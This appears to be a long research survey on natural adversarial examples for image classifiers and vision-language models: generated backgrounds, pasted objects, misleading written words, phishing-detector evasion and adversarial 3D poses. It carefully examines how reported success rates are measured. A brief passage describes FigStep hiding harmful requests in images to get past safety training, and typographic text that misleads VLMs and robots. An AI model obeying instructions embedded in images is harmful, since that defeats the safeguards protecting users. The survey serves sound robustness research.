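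The test set has 3,764 pictures with changed backgrounds, mainly because the team tried so many backgrounds. It contains about 8 pictures for each background, 11 for each texture and 18 for each material. If the team tried every pairing equally often, a change of material was more than twice as likely as a change of background to produce a picture for the test set. The failures clustered in particular pairs of object and setting, so the results don't support a general list of backgrounds that cause failures.

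Zhang, Pan and colleagues did not look for the same combinations in real photographs, but a training experiment offers some indirect evidence. They gave a ResNet-18 additional training on the easy generated pictures, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and places, it rose from 21.5% to 26.1%, slightly more than with additional ImageNet photographs. Training on generated scenes therefore also helped the network with real ones, though the gain was much smaller.

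### Tests of vision-language models

MiniGPT-4 and the LLaVA models scored higher on ImageNet-D because they were given a different question. Zhang, Pan and colleagues asked them to choose between the true class and the wrong class that CLIP had ranked highest, so guessing would give 50%. The first LLaVA model scored 36.3% on materials, well below guessing, which means it tended to share CLIP's mistakes. LLaVA-NeXT also scored below 50% on textures. On ordinary photographs, these two models had scored 79% and 86% in the same two-way test.

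Hu and colleagues asked vision-language models to choose between a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus. They made the pictures with gradients from a small CLIP model, which got 97.5% of them wrong. LLaVA-1.5 got 22.2% wrong and Qwen2.5-VL got 35.1% wrong, excluding pictures whose unattacked version the model misclassified. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only about 40 pictures, so the gap between the two models could be chance.

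*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests newer models by changing a picture through its code in a generative model and separately rewording the accompanying question or caption, rather than by searching over descriptions of images. It looks for cases where the tested model fails only when both are changed. The generative model, a VQGAN, stores a picture as a 32-by-32 grid of entries from a list of 8,192 visual building blocks. VLTest replaces each of the 15 most frequent entries in the grid with another entry throughout the picture. In one example, this changed the shading of some donuts, and the question "What color are the donuts?" became "Which color do these donuts have?" The tested model answered "brown" when only one of these changes was made and "yellow" when both were.

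Each test therefore has four parts: the starting pair, the changed picture with the old text, the old picture with the new text, and both changes together. A failure counts as joint only if the model is right on the first three parts and wrong on the fourth, and the correct answer is the same for all four. Before it is given the tested model's output, another vision-language model, Llama 4 Maverick, judges whether the correct answer has changed. The old picture also passes through the VQGAN once, because this step alone changed the tested models' answers on 4% to 9% of the starting pairs. The Adversarial Scenario Attack has no comparable control for the effect of its editor.

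Two graduate students labelled each case in a sample of the judge's decisions, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with 89.5% to 94.6% of VLTest's reported joint failures, depending on the task. This check covered six older systems, each built for a single task. The table gives joint failures per 1,000 combined tests for four general-purpose models, and nobody measured the judge's accuracy on those models.

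| Model | Matching captions | Judging statements about two pictures | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 169 | 148 | 250 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 136 | 112 | 176 |
| GPT-4o mini | 140 | 122 | 173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127 | 125 | 194 |

Between 11% and 25% of the combined tests produced a failure that neither change caused alone. These are not error rates for ordinary use, because Duan and colleagues started only from pairs that a model answered correctly and then made many variants of each. The figures for the two commercial models come from 38 to 45 starting pairs per task. Within the Qwen family, the larger model had 20% to 29% fewer failures. The tested version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

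## Pasted objects, words and backgrounds that change a classifier's answer

Many of the errors found by the searches over written descriptions came from an object's surroundings or from a second object in the picture. An attacker who already knows what misleads a classifier can cut it out of one photograph, paste it into another and check the answer, all without an image generator. The hard part is knowing what to paste. In 2019 researchers found candidates by studying a network's internals by eye, and by 2022 a program could find them without human help.

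### A baseball beside a grey whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps the features that GoogLeNet learned to detect. Each layer of the network turns each small region of a photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, called activations. The team ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the activations for one random region of each. An algorithm placed these lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The team then divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image that would produce that average. One area of the resulting atlas shows fur and eyes, another water and another lettering.

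They also estimated which classes each cell supports. If $h$ is a list of activations and $s_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, the contribution of $h$ to that score is roughly

$$a_c = h \cdot \nabla_h s_c ,$$

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which the score rises with it. To compare two classes, they arranged the cells by the difference between their contributions to each.

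One of the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. So the team pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". When they made the ball larger, the answer became "baseball".

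Other pairs of classes also suggested objects to add. The network apparently recognised a scuba diver's air tanks with detectors it had learned for steam locomotives, so adding a locomotive to a picture of a snorkel might make it answer "scuba diver". Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan shifted the answer towards "wok", though less strongly.

Carter and colleagues tested how often such guesses work by trying ten pasted pictures per pair of classes on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original class. The answer changed to the intended wrong class for about 2 in 5 photographs, and for about 1 in 2 when they chose the best corner and size. They also compared each pasted picture with a patch of random noise, because any patch can hide part of the whale. They acknowledge that ordinary adversarial patches, whose pixels a program optimises, work far more reliably. They tested only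 one network, and for some pairs of classes they found nothing to paste.

### Features drawn by a generator

The atlas shows what a network associates with a class in general, and a person has to notice the odd association. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead searched for features that change a classifier's answer from one chosen class to another. They had white-box access to the classifier, a ResNet-50.

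The method makes a square patch with BigGAN, the ImageNet generator, and adjusts the generator's internal activations by an amount $\delta$. It looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log f(\tilde y \mid A(x,\delta,t,l))\big] + R(\delta),$$

where $A(x,\delta,t,l)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch pasted in at place $l$ after a random distortion $t$, such as blurring or rotation, and $\tilde y$ is the wrong class. The average runs over many photographs of the source class, many places and many distortions, so the patch can't depend on the details of any one of them. The term $R$ penalises fine, noisy patterns. Because the generator draws the patch, the result tends to contain shapes and colours that a person can describe.

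The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that a bee with coloured balls looks like a fly to this network. But the patches might have worked through some hidden pattern instead, so the team tested the idea by pasting in an ordinary object with coloured circles, a traffic light. In one picture, this changed the classifier's answer from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. In another test, blue objects made it mistake Indian elephants for African ones.

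These demonstrations show that such attacks exist, but they don't give a success rate. For most of the attacks, the team tried no more than ten natural pictures, and the published examples are the six photographs out of 50 on which the target's confidence rose most.

The team tested the generated patches more thoroughly. They made 100 patches, with extra terms in the loss to keep them from looking like the target class. They then printed the ten strongest and photographed each beside nine household objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong class was 31%, more than half of what the patches achieved without printing. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

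### Automating the guess

A person still had to look at the generated patches and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced that person with a search through a large pool of pictures. They called it SNAFUE, for "Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings", and applied it to a ResNet-18. For an attack that should turn photocopiers into printers, it works as follows:

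1. Make 30 synthetic patches much as in the 2021 study, and keep the ten that are best at turning photocopiers into printers. A second classifier penalises patches that themselves look like printers.
2. Run these ten patches and about 250,000 natural images through the target network, and record the activations just before its final layer. The natural images need this only once, however many attacks follow.
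3. Find the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Skip every image for which "printer" is among the network's ten most likely answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random places into 50 photographs of photocopiers, and keep the ten that raise the confidence in "printer" most.

The similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations,

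$$S_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_j\|},$$

for natural image $i$ and synthetic patch $j$. Before computing it, the program multiplies activation $k$ of every synthetic patch by $\max(0,\, 1-\sigma_k/\mu_k)$, where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation over the ten patches. Activations that all ten patches share therefore count most. The program also gives more weight to the patches that fooled the network best.

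For the photocopiers, the search returned pictures of cats. It also found that adding a cat to an image of an envelope makes the classifier label it a carton, and that adding a young child to an image of a tandem bicycle makes it label the image a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training data, and ImageNet's photographs of cartons plausibly include some with cats in them. They attribute other errors to the network's internal representation, which seems to treat black-and-white birds and killer whales as similar, and likewise red cars and fiddler crabs.

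The search reproduced all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks the team knew of, including those of Carter and colleagues. The team then ran it on 5,000 class pairs, matching each ImageNet class with the five the network most often confuses with it. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of patched photographs that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share of the same photographs that it assigns to that class without the patch.

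| Pairs of classes | Patches tested | Success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Often confused, all ten patches per pair | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Often confused, best patch per pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Clothing turned into traffic objects, all ten patches per pair | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

The team chose the patches using 50 photographs per class and seems to have measured their success on the same 50, which would inflate these rates somewhat. Even so, for four out of five pairs, no patch works on half the photographs, although the pairs were chosen because the network already confuses them.

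The third row comes from a test with unrelated classes. The team wanted to know how a car's vision system might miss a pedestrian, so they looked for patches that make a classifier mistake clothes, such as jeans or a cardigan, for objects such as traffic lights or tow trucks. Most synthetic patches worked on more than half of the photographs, but almost no natural patches did. For 87 of the 100 class pairs, the search did find a natural patch that worked on at least one photograph. Either natural objects can rarely cause errors between such unrelated classes, or the search fails to find the ones that can.

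### Whether the classifier is wrong about a picture with two things in it

Pasting an object into a picture can change the correct answer, so a classifier that changes its answer has not always made a mistake. ImageNet classifiers learn from photographs with one label each, and they give a single answer for the whole picture even when it shows two objects. When Carter and colleagues enlarged a baseball beside a whale and the network answered "baseball", that answer matched an object plainly in the picture.

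The objection is much weaker if a picture may have several correct labels. Let $O(x)$ be the set of classes that people would accept for the picture $x$, and count an error only when $f(x) \notin O(x)$. For the whale and the small ball, $O(x)$ contains "grey whale" and "baseball", so "great white shark" is an error. The network is also wrong when it labels a picture of an envelope and a cat "carton". An attack can meet this standard if its target class is absent from both source pictures.
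Counting every change of answer as a success doesn't meet it, because the count includes cases in which the classifier names the pasted object.

A pasted object or patch may itself resemble the target class. In the 2021 study, Casper and colleagues also pasted bees into pictures of traffic lights to get the answer "fly". They don't claim that these examples are necessarily adversarial, since a bee in a corner of the picture looks a lot like a fly. They also discuss a generated patch that shows a crane but has a pattern and colours similar to those of a pufferfish, the target class. The image may look more like a pufferfish when shrunk to the size of a patch.

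SNAFUE is meant to exclude such cases by skipping images for which the target is among the network's ten most likely answers. But this filter relies on the network under attack. In one failure the team reports, the search changed the network's answer from hippopotamus to Indian elephant by pasting in images of African elephants, which had passed the filter. Most people would say the composite shows an elephant, but few would be sure of the species.

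A control experiment from 2022 helps gauge how much this objection matters. It used patches cut from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened just as strictly. Of these, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of the adversarial patches. Patches showing part of the real object were therefore only about one and a half times as likely to reach that rate as patches the network doesn't classify as the target. This supports the claim that the network is making mistakes, unless many of the adversarial patches resemble their targets as the elephants did.

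In a similar control, the 2021 study pasted in photographs of the target class, using smaller patches, random target classes and no screening. The classifier gave the target class an average confidence of only 0.24%. A small second object doesn't usually become the classifier's answer just by being there, so when a pasted picture of something other than the target class does change the answer, the presence of two objects isn't enough to explain it.

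None of the three studies reports asking people what they saw in the composites, so none can give a validated success rate.

### Backgrounds that outweigh the object

The objection mostly doesn't apply to a misleading background, provided that the background doesn't contain a second object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made pictures with misleading backgrounds from ImageNet photographs. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and used 450 test photographs for each broad class.

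They made each background by removing the rectangle around the object and filling the picture with copies of a strip from outside that rectangle. They avoided filling the hole with a generative model, because it might have learned to put an insect on a flower. They cut out each foreground object along its outline with a standard algorithm. They then checked the test images by hand and discarded badly cut objects, as well as backgrounds that still showed something of the original class.

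The main comparison is between the same cut-out object on a background from its own class and on one from a random class. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the new background. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Random guessing would give 11%.

| Training images | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Background alone |
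|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 17.8% |
| Nine classes, large set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 43.6% |
| Nine classes, small set | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Nine classes, small set, random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |

For the network trained on all of ImageNet, cutting out the object and pasting it onto a new background of the right kind lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and using the wrong kind of background lowered it by another 6. Part of any failure on a composite may therefore come from the pasting itself. The networks trained on nine classes relied much more on the background. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the number of classes nor the amount of data explains much of this difference.

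They then looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. For 67% of those objects, at least one insect background had this effect.

The 87.5% is a worst case over many attempts. If every test photograph supplied a background, each object was tried on 3,600 of them. With one random background per object, the same kind of network was wrong about 24% of the time, and some of those errors come from the pasting itself. In unaltered photographs, the original background misled a network trained on the small set in only 3% of cases, while the network needed the background to get the right answer in about 35%. An attacker who can try thousands of backgrounds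 will usually find one that works, but that success rate is a poor guide to how often backgrounds cause errors in ordinary photographs.

Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly removed the effect (last row of the table), but it lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86% to 73%. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones were better at identifying the class from the background alone and were also less affected by a misleading background.

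Random backgrounds don't show whether an unlikely setting harms recognition more than one that is just different. *ImageNet-D* had already tested unusual settings using generated backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as the setting becomes less related in meaning to the object. As a control, the study also pasted the cut-out objects onto plain black, plain white and random noise to measure how well a model recognises them without a scene.

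### Written words as pasted objects

Since CLIP's release, attackers have also been able to paste a word into a picture. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the class name whose embedding best matches the picture's embedding.

CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and when a picture contains writing, its caption often repeats the words. CLIP's image encoder has therefore learned to read to some extent, and it gives a picture of the word "lemon" an embedding close to that of the class name "lemon". If someone sticks a note with that word on a mug, both the word and the mug affect the picture's embedding, and CLIP can classify the mug as a lemon.

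According to *QuISE* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a misleading label could override what a picture showed when CLIP classified it. An attacker can carry out this typographic attack with only a pen, by writing the name of the wrong class. *QuISE* also reports that in 2022 Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau traced the effect to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts.

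Later attacks tailor the text to the image. In 2024, Qraitem and colleagues had a vision-language model write misleading text for each picture. SceneTAP plans both the words and their placement so that they look like a natural part of the scene. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), SceneTAP also misled vision-language models when its text appeared in physical surroundings.

The broadest measurement comes from SCAM, a collection of photographs of real objects with misleading text. According to *Not What You Asked For*, the text lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models. The weakness was therefore not confined to the original CLIP, though the average doesn't show how the strongest models did. Text added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten notes, so researchers can test a model without taking new photographs. *Not What You Asked For* itself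 used printed stickers to attack household robots that handle objects, where an error can make the robot pick up the wrong thing.

Reading is often the right way to recognise something. The word "honey" is the best clue to what is in an opaque jar, and a model that ignored all writing would do worse on many photographs. The model errs when it answers a question about the object with the word. A person asked what the mug is would not say "lemon", so $O(x)$ does not contain that answer, even though the word is in the picture. With a model that takes questions, the attacker's word and the right answer are easier to tell apart, because the user can specify whether the question is about the object or the writing.

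A model that reads text better may still not see what people see. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one of two layers of text in pictures where people can read both. *QuISE* also surveys attacks that use the writing as an instruction. FigStep, for instance, puts a harmful request into an image to get around safety training that works on typed text. These attacks aim to control what the model does, so their images need not be adversarial in the sense of causing a wrong label.

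### What real attackers do to their pictures

Most of the evidence on real attackers comes from phishing, where a web page imitates a company's login page to steal passwords. Some detectors take a screenshot of the page, recognise the brand by its logo or layout, and check whether the web address belongs to that brand. The attacker needs a page that people mistake for the company's own but that the detector doesn't flag.

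Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied such pages in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. A security company then gave them data from a deep-learning phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort, as Apruzzese explained in a talk on the paper. The team examined phishing pages from this group and published screenshots of 100 of them.

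The finding fits the title's description of how real attackers work, but the sample is limited. It comes from one company and one month, and it includes only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain, so any page that passed with high confidence is missing. A screenshot also doesn't show how its maker arrived at the design.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, a larger study from 2025, tested detectors on 451,000 real phishing sites and found that they did much worse than on the curated collections researchers normally use. Thousands of failures examined by hand showed three ways attackers got through: some pages attacked the steps of the detection process directly, some imitated harmless logos, and some left the logo out. Leaving it out works because a detector that can't recognise the brand has no web address to compare.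 None of these methods requires knowledge of the classifier's weights.

A phishing page altered to evade a detector must still deceive people. In a user study, Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, found that people noticed added typing errors more readily than a replaced background, although the background changes far more of the picture. A limit on pixel changes would therefore treat the less noticeable change as the larger one. *From ML to LLM* (2024) tested several detectors on phishing pages altered by a program. A detector built on a multimodal language model performed better than the older ones but still missed some pages, and many of the altered pages also deceived people in the paper's user study.

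Reports of "real-world" attacks outside phishing should be read with caution. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Academics had carried out some of these attacks without malice, and it is not clear who else would want to. People have used compositing maliciously, however, by inserting other pictures into pornographic images to get them past content filters. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues cite this example from a 2019 study of illicit online advertising.

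## A school bus on its side: searching the poses of rendered objects

An attacker with a 3D model of an object can fool a classifier by rotating or moving the object, without pasting anything beside it. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) did this with 30 objects, including a school bus and a fire engine, in *Strike (with) a Pose*. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, correctly classified the median object in only about 3% of randomly chosen poses. How much this result reveals about classifiers depends on which poses the team sampled and whether people could have identified the objects in them.

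### Six numbers for a pose

The renderer $R$ takes five inputs. The object's shape is a mesh of triangles with corner positions $V$, and its texture $T$ is a set of flat images wrapped around the mesh. The other inputs are a background picture $B$, the camera settings $C$ and the lights $L$. Together they make up $\phi = \{V, T, B, C, L\}$. The attacker keeps all of these fixed and changes only the pose $w$, which consists of three angles and three coordinates. Yaw turns the object around its vertical axis, as when a bus turns a corner, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it onto its side. The coordinates move it across the picture, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. For a wrong class $t$, the attacker looks for

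$$w^* = \arg\max_w f(t \mid R(w; \phi)),$$

where $f(t \mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence in $t$.

Alcorn and colleagues varied only the pose because they wanted to find errors that could occur with ordinary photos. A camera could photograph a tipped-over bus, but would almost never capture the exact pixel pattern of a perturbation attack. A pose also takes only six numbers to describe, few enough for random sampling to work. They used a plain grey background so that scenery couldn't influence the classifier's answer.

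They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognised well in ordinary views. Twenty were vehicles and ten were other things found in traffic, such as a traffic light and an umbrella. In 36 common views of each object, from 12 directions and three distances, the classifier was right 83.23% of the time, against 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. So the renderer alone doesn't cause the failures, although the team had chosen the models partly because the classifier recognised them in such views.

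### Three ways to search

The simplest search picks poses at random. It chooses each angle from the full circle and each coordinate from a range that keeps the object's centre in the picture.

To reach a particular wrong class, the attacker can follow a slope instead. An ordinary renderer doesn't supply one, but it is fast, so the attacker can render the scene twice with slightly different values of one number $w_i$ and compare the losses:

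$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(w_i + h/2) - \mathcal{L}(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i - \gamma \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}.$$

This is the method of finite differences. The loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\log f(t \mid R(w;\phi))$, and the team set both $h$ and the step size $\gamma$ to 0.001.

As an invented example, suppose the bus has a yaw of 0.6 radians (about 34°), the target is "snowplough", and the classifier gives that class a confidence of about 10%. The attacker renders the bus at 0.6005 and 0.5995 radians and gets losses of 2.3006 and 2.3046. The slope is $(2.3006 - 2.3046)/0.001 = -4$, so with a step size of 0.001 the new yaw is $0.6 + 0.001 \times 4 = 0.604$ radians. The bus has turned by about a quarter of a degree, and the classifier is slightly more confident that it is a snowplough. The real search stores each angle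 as a cosine and a sine, so that 359° and 1° are treated as close together. It therefore adjusts nine numbers, which takes 18 renders per step, for 100 steps.

The third search uses a differentiable renderer. In an ordinary renderer, moving an edge slightly either leaves a pixel unchanged or makes it jump to another colour, so the slope of the pixel's colour with respect to the edge's position is zero or undefined. The differentiable renderer makes the change gradual, but it was several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary one and produced worse pictures.

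For each object, Alcorn and colleagues targeted the 50 wrong classes that random sampling had produced most often. All three searches started from the best of 300 random poses, spread evenly over 30 distances, and then ran for 100 iterations.

| Search | Runs that reached the target (median) | Highest confidence in the target (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the most promising distances | 78% | 0.29 |
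| Finite differences, ordinary renderer | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Random search does well here partly because the targets are the classes it had already found. It also seems to have had a smaller budget, since it draws one pose per iteration while finite differences need 18 renders. The differentiable renderer's gradients were noisy, and its lighting and meshes differed somewhat, so the team doesn't treat the renderer's results as directly comparable. The best method needed only black-box access, as long as the classifier output its confidence scores.

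### Three million poses per object

The team rendered every object in a million random poses under each of three lighting settings. The classifier's median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%, and the mean was 7.1%. The median is the source of the often-repeated statement that the classifier misreads 97% of poses. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, and was 3.48% for the school bus.

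The wrong answers covered 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 still covered 797 classes, with a median of 240 different wrong labels per object. The classifier's median confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right.

Accuracy changed by a median of only 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst lighting settings. But a classifier that is right 3% of the time can't get much worse, so this doesn't show that lighting is unimportant in ordinary views.

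In another experiment the team started from random poses that the classifier got right and changed one number at a time. The median smallest change that caused an error was 8.02° of pitch, 9.17° of roll, 10.31° of yaw, a sideways shift of two pixels, or a 5.4% change in the area the object covered. Many poses withstood larger changes. Correctly classified poses in the random sample also lie in small regions, usually close to poses that cause errors, so these figures don't show that the classifier fails on a bus seen from the front when it tilts by 8°.

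### What the 97% counts

The 97% depends on both the classifier and how the poses were sampled. Hull and colleagues repeat it in their survey as a share of "the pose space", which makes it sound like a property of the classifier alone.

Alcorn and colleagues report no human labels for the sampled poses. They say that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, and they publish examples but don't estimate the number. Their "human visual Turing test" checked whether the renders look like photographs. They also say that assigning an arbitrary pose to one of the classes is an ill-posed task. The 97% is an attack success rate, and the rate validated by people is unknown.

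Some of the pictures must be hard for reasons other than rotation. The object's centre could lie anywhere in the frame, so parts of the object were often cut off. Distance from the camera also varied widely. In the differentiable renderer's set-up, which the team matched closely to the main one, objects were 2 to 30 units away, while the common views used 4, 6 and 8 units. If the main experiment used the same range, about four in five random poses showed the object smaller than any common view did. Correct answers were concentrated at short distances.

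Distance alone can't explain the errors, however. The team ran the same random search on three footballs, which look much the same from every side, and the classifier's error was only 4% or 5%. Small, off-centre objects therefore don't always fool the classifier, though a football's pattern may be unusually easy to recognise.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, separated the difficulties. They tested 38 networks on 17 rendered objects that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised well when upright. Turning an object around one axis, at a fixed size, lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points on average. When they turned it around all three axes and also changed its size, the drop ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points, depending on the network. For most networks, a simple product predicted the combined accuracy well:

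$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{turned and resized}) \approx P(\text{right} \mid \text{turned}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{resized}).$$

A network that is right on 30% of rotations and 30% of sizes would then be right on only 9% of the combinations. A figure as low as 3% is less surprising when a test varies rotation, size and position at once.

The scoring is also strict. The eight objects with the lowest accuracies, all below 1%, are the jeep, moving van, beach wagon (an estate car), minivan, minibus, pickup, tow truck and police van. ImageNet has a separate class for each, and a person who saw one from below might also pick the wrong class.

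From some viewpoints, nobody can tell what an object is. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, call a viewpoint accidental if the camera lines up with an object so that its shape disappears, as when a painting is seen edge-on. They looked for views where a small camera movement greatly changes a model's internal features, flagged the most extreme 3%, and used clustering to divide these into accidental and unusual views. On rendered household products, CLIP had the right class among its five best guesses for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unusual ones and 3.0% of accidental ones. It would be unfair to count most accidental views against the classifier. They seem to be rare, at least when the camera circles an upright object, but random tumbling may produce more.

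### Transfer when almost everything fails

Alcorn and colleagues also took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested them on two other classifiers. AlexNet got a median of 99.9% wrong, and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet's median error on random poses of the same objects was already 99.67%, so selecting poses that fooled Inception-v3 added about 0.2 percentage points, even though the two transfer rates look like the highest of any attack described so far. The paper gives no such baseline for ResNet-50.

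The wrong labels are better evidence of a shared weakness. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its own. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be much rarer, unless a few labels dominate.

The test of YOLOv3, a detector that finds and names objects in a picture, used random poses that Inception-v3 had recognised with high confidence as a control. On 13 objects that it recognised well, YOLOv3 was right for 81.0% of these poses and for 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misread. For the school bus, the rates were 60% and 0.3%. Both systems fail on many of the same poses. Some of these poses may be hard for people too, which would also lead to agreement between networks.

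### From renders to photographs

A classifier might fail on a render because it looks artificial. To test this, the team took photographs of objects from the internet, erased each object, and placed a matching 3D model in the same pose on the same background. Inception-v3 gave the render and the photograph the same label in 71.43% of the 56 pairs, which suggests that the renders are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for photographs.

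They then collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misread, five for each object, and reproduced their poses in renders. The classifier misread 98.3% of the renders when the photograph looked unlike ImageNet's usual pictures, and about 55% when it looked ordinary. The 98.3% has the same problem as the transfer rates, because the classifier misreads almost any render in an odd pose. The photographs are more convincing because they show that such errors occur with real objects, as do the team's videos of a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles. But the team picked both the photographs and the video frames because the classifier failed on them, so neither shows how often it fails.

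Abbas and Deny measured this on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around real objects. Accuracy averaged only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, a much smaller drop than for the rendered objects. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the videos as on the photographs. People who film a chair don't usually turn it upside down, so the videos probably contain few of the worst poses. For a camera that mostly records upright objects, the video results are still a better guide than the 97% figure.

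### Changing the light, the surface and the scenery

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, had already attacked other inputs of a renderer, but they wanted the change to the picture to stay invisible. They therefore let no colour value move by more than 18 of its 255 levels. The targets were two networks that classified rendered objects into 55 categories.

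| What the attack changes | Success, AlexNet | Success, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Directions in which the surface faces | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| All three scene properties | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Attacks that changed the scene were harder than attacks on pixels and left more visible traces. They succeeded most often when the attacker had the most freedom. Surface directions can be set separately for every pixel, so changing them is close to changing the pixels directly, and the new directions need not belong to any solid object. Changing the material affects many pixels at once and rarely fools the network within the limit. Zeng and colleagues also tried to reproduce successful pixel perturbations by changing the scene, but could not. Ordinary perturbations therefore seem to have no counterpart in lighting,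 material or shape, or at least none that their search could find.

Alcorn and colleagues wrote their own code to test a single kind of change. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general tool for such tests. A user supplies 3D objects, surroundings and a classifier, lists the changes to try (such as rotation, zoom, background or texture) and chooses a rule for searching the combinations. The program renders the scenes, records the classifier's answers and shows which settings led to errors. It can also match each pixel to the part of the object's surface it shows, then colour each part by how accurate the classifier is when that part is visible.

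They tested it on a ResNet-18 with objects from 16 ImageNet classes. As with the footballs, orientation mattered little for a tennis ball and a lot for a drill. The tool also finds failures that only a combination of factors causes. The network usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not when it was also in front of one brightly lit mountain scene. When they covered objects in animal skins, the network misclassified 90% to 95% of those it had previously got right, usually because it classified them by the skin.

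Leclerc and colleagues found that the network recognised a coffee mug most easily against skies and fields and least easily indoors, where mugs belong. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that classifiers rely on familiar backgrounds. They attribute the result to clutter, since plain backgrounds contain less that could interfere with recognition. However, the network recognised this mug in only 13.4% of easy views on plain white, so the mug is a poor object for measuring how backgrounds affect recognition. They also report that the failures found with the tool occur with physical objects.

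### People and networks on the same rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) ran the missing human test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed people and models 147 pictures of 51 rendered objects, either upright or rotated, without a background, and had them choose between two names for each. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated pictures, about the same as for the upright ones. Five image classifiers were right on 99.6% of the upright pictures but only 67.1% of the rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

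The selection was unfair to the networks. The team had chosen 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another classifier, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and the wrong name usually came from EfficientNet's own guesses. On the 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers reached 80.0% and people nearly 100%, so a smaller gap remains. The five networks still scored between 91% and 100% when objects were tilted up to 10° from upright.

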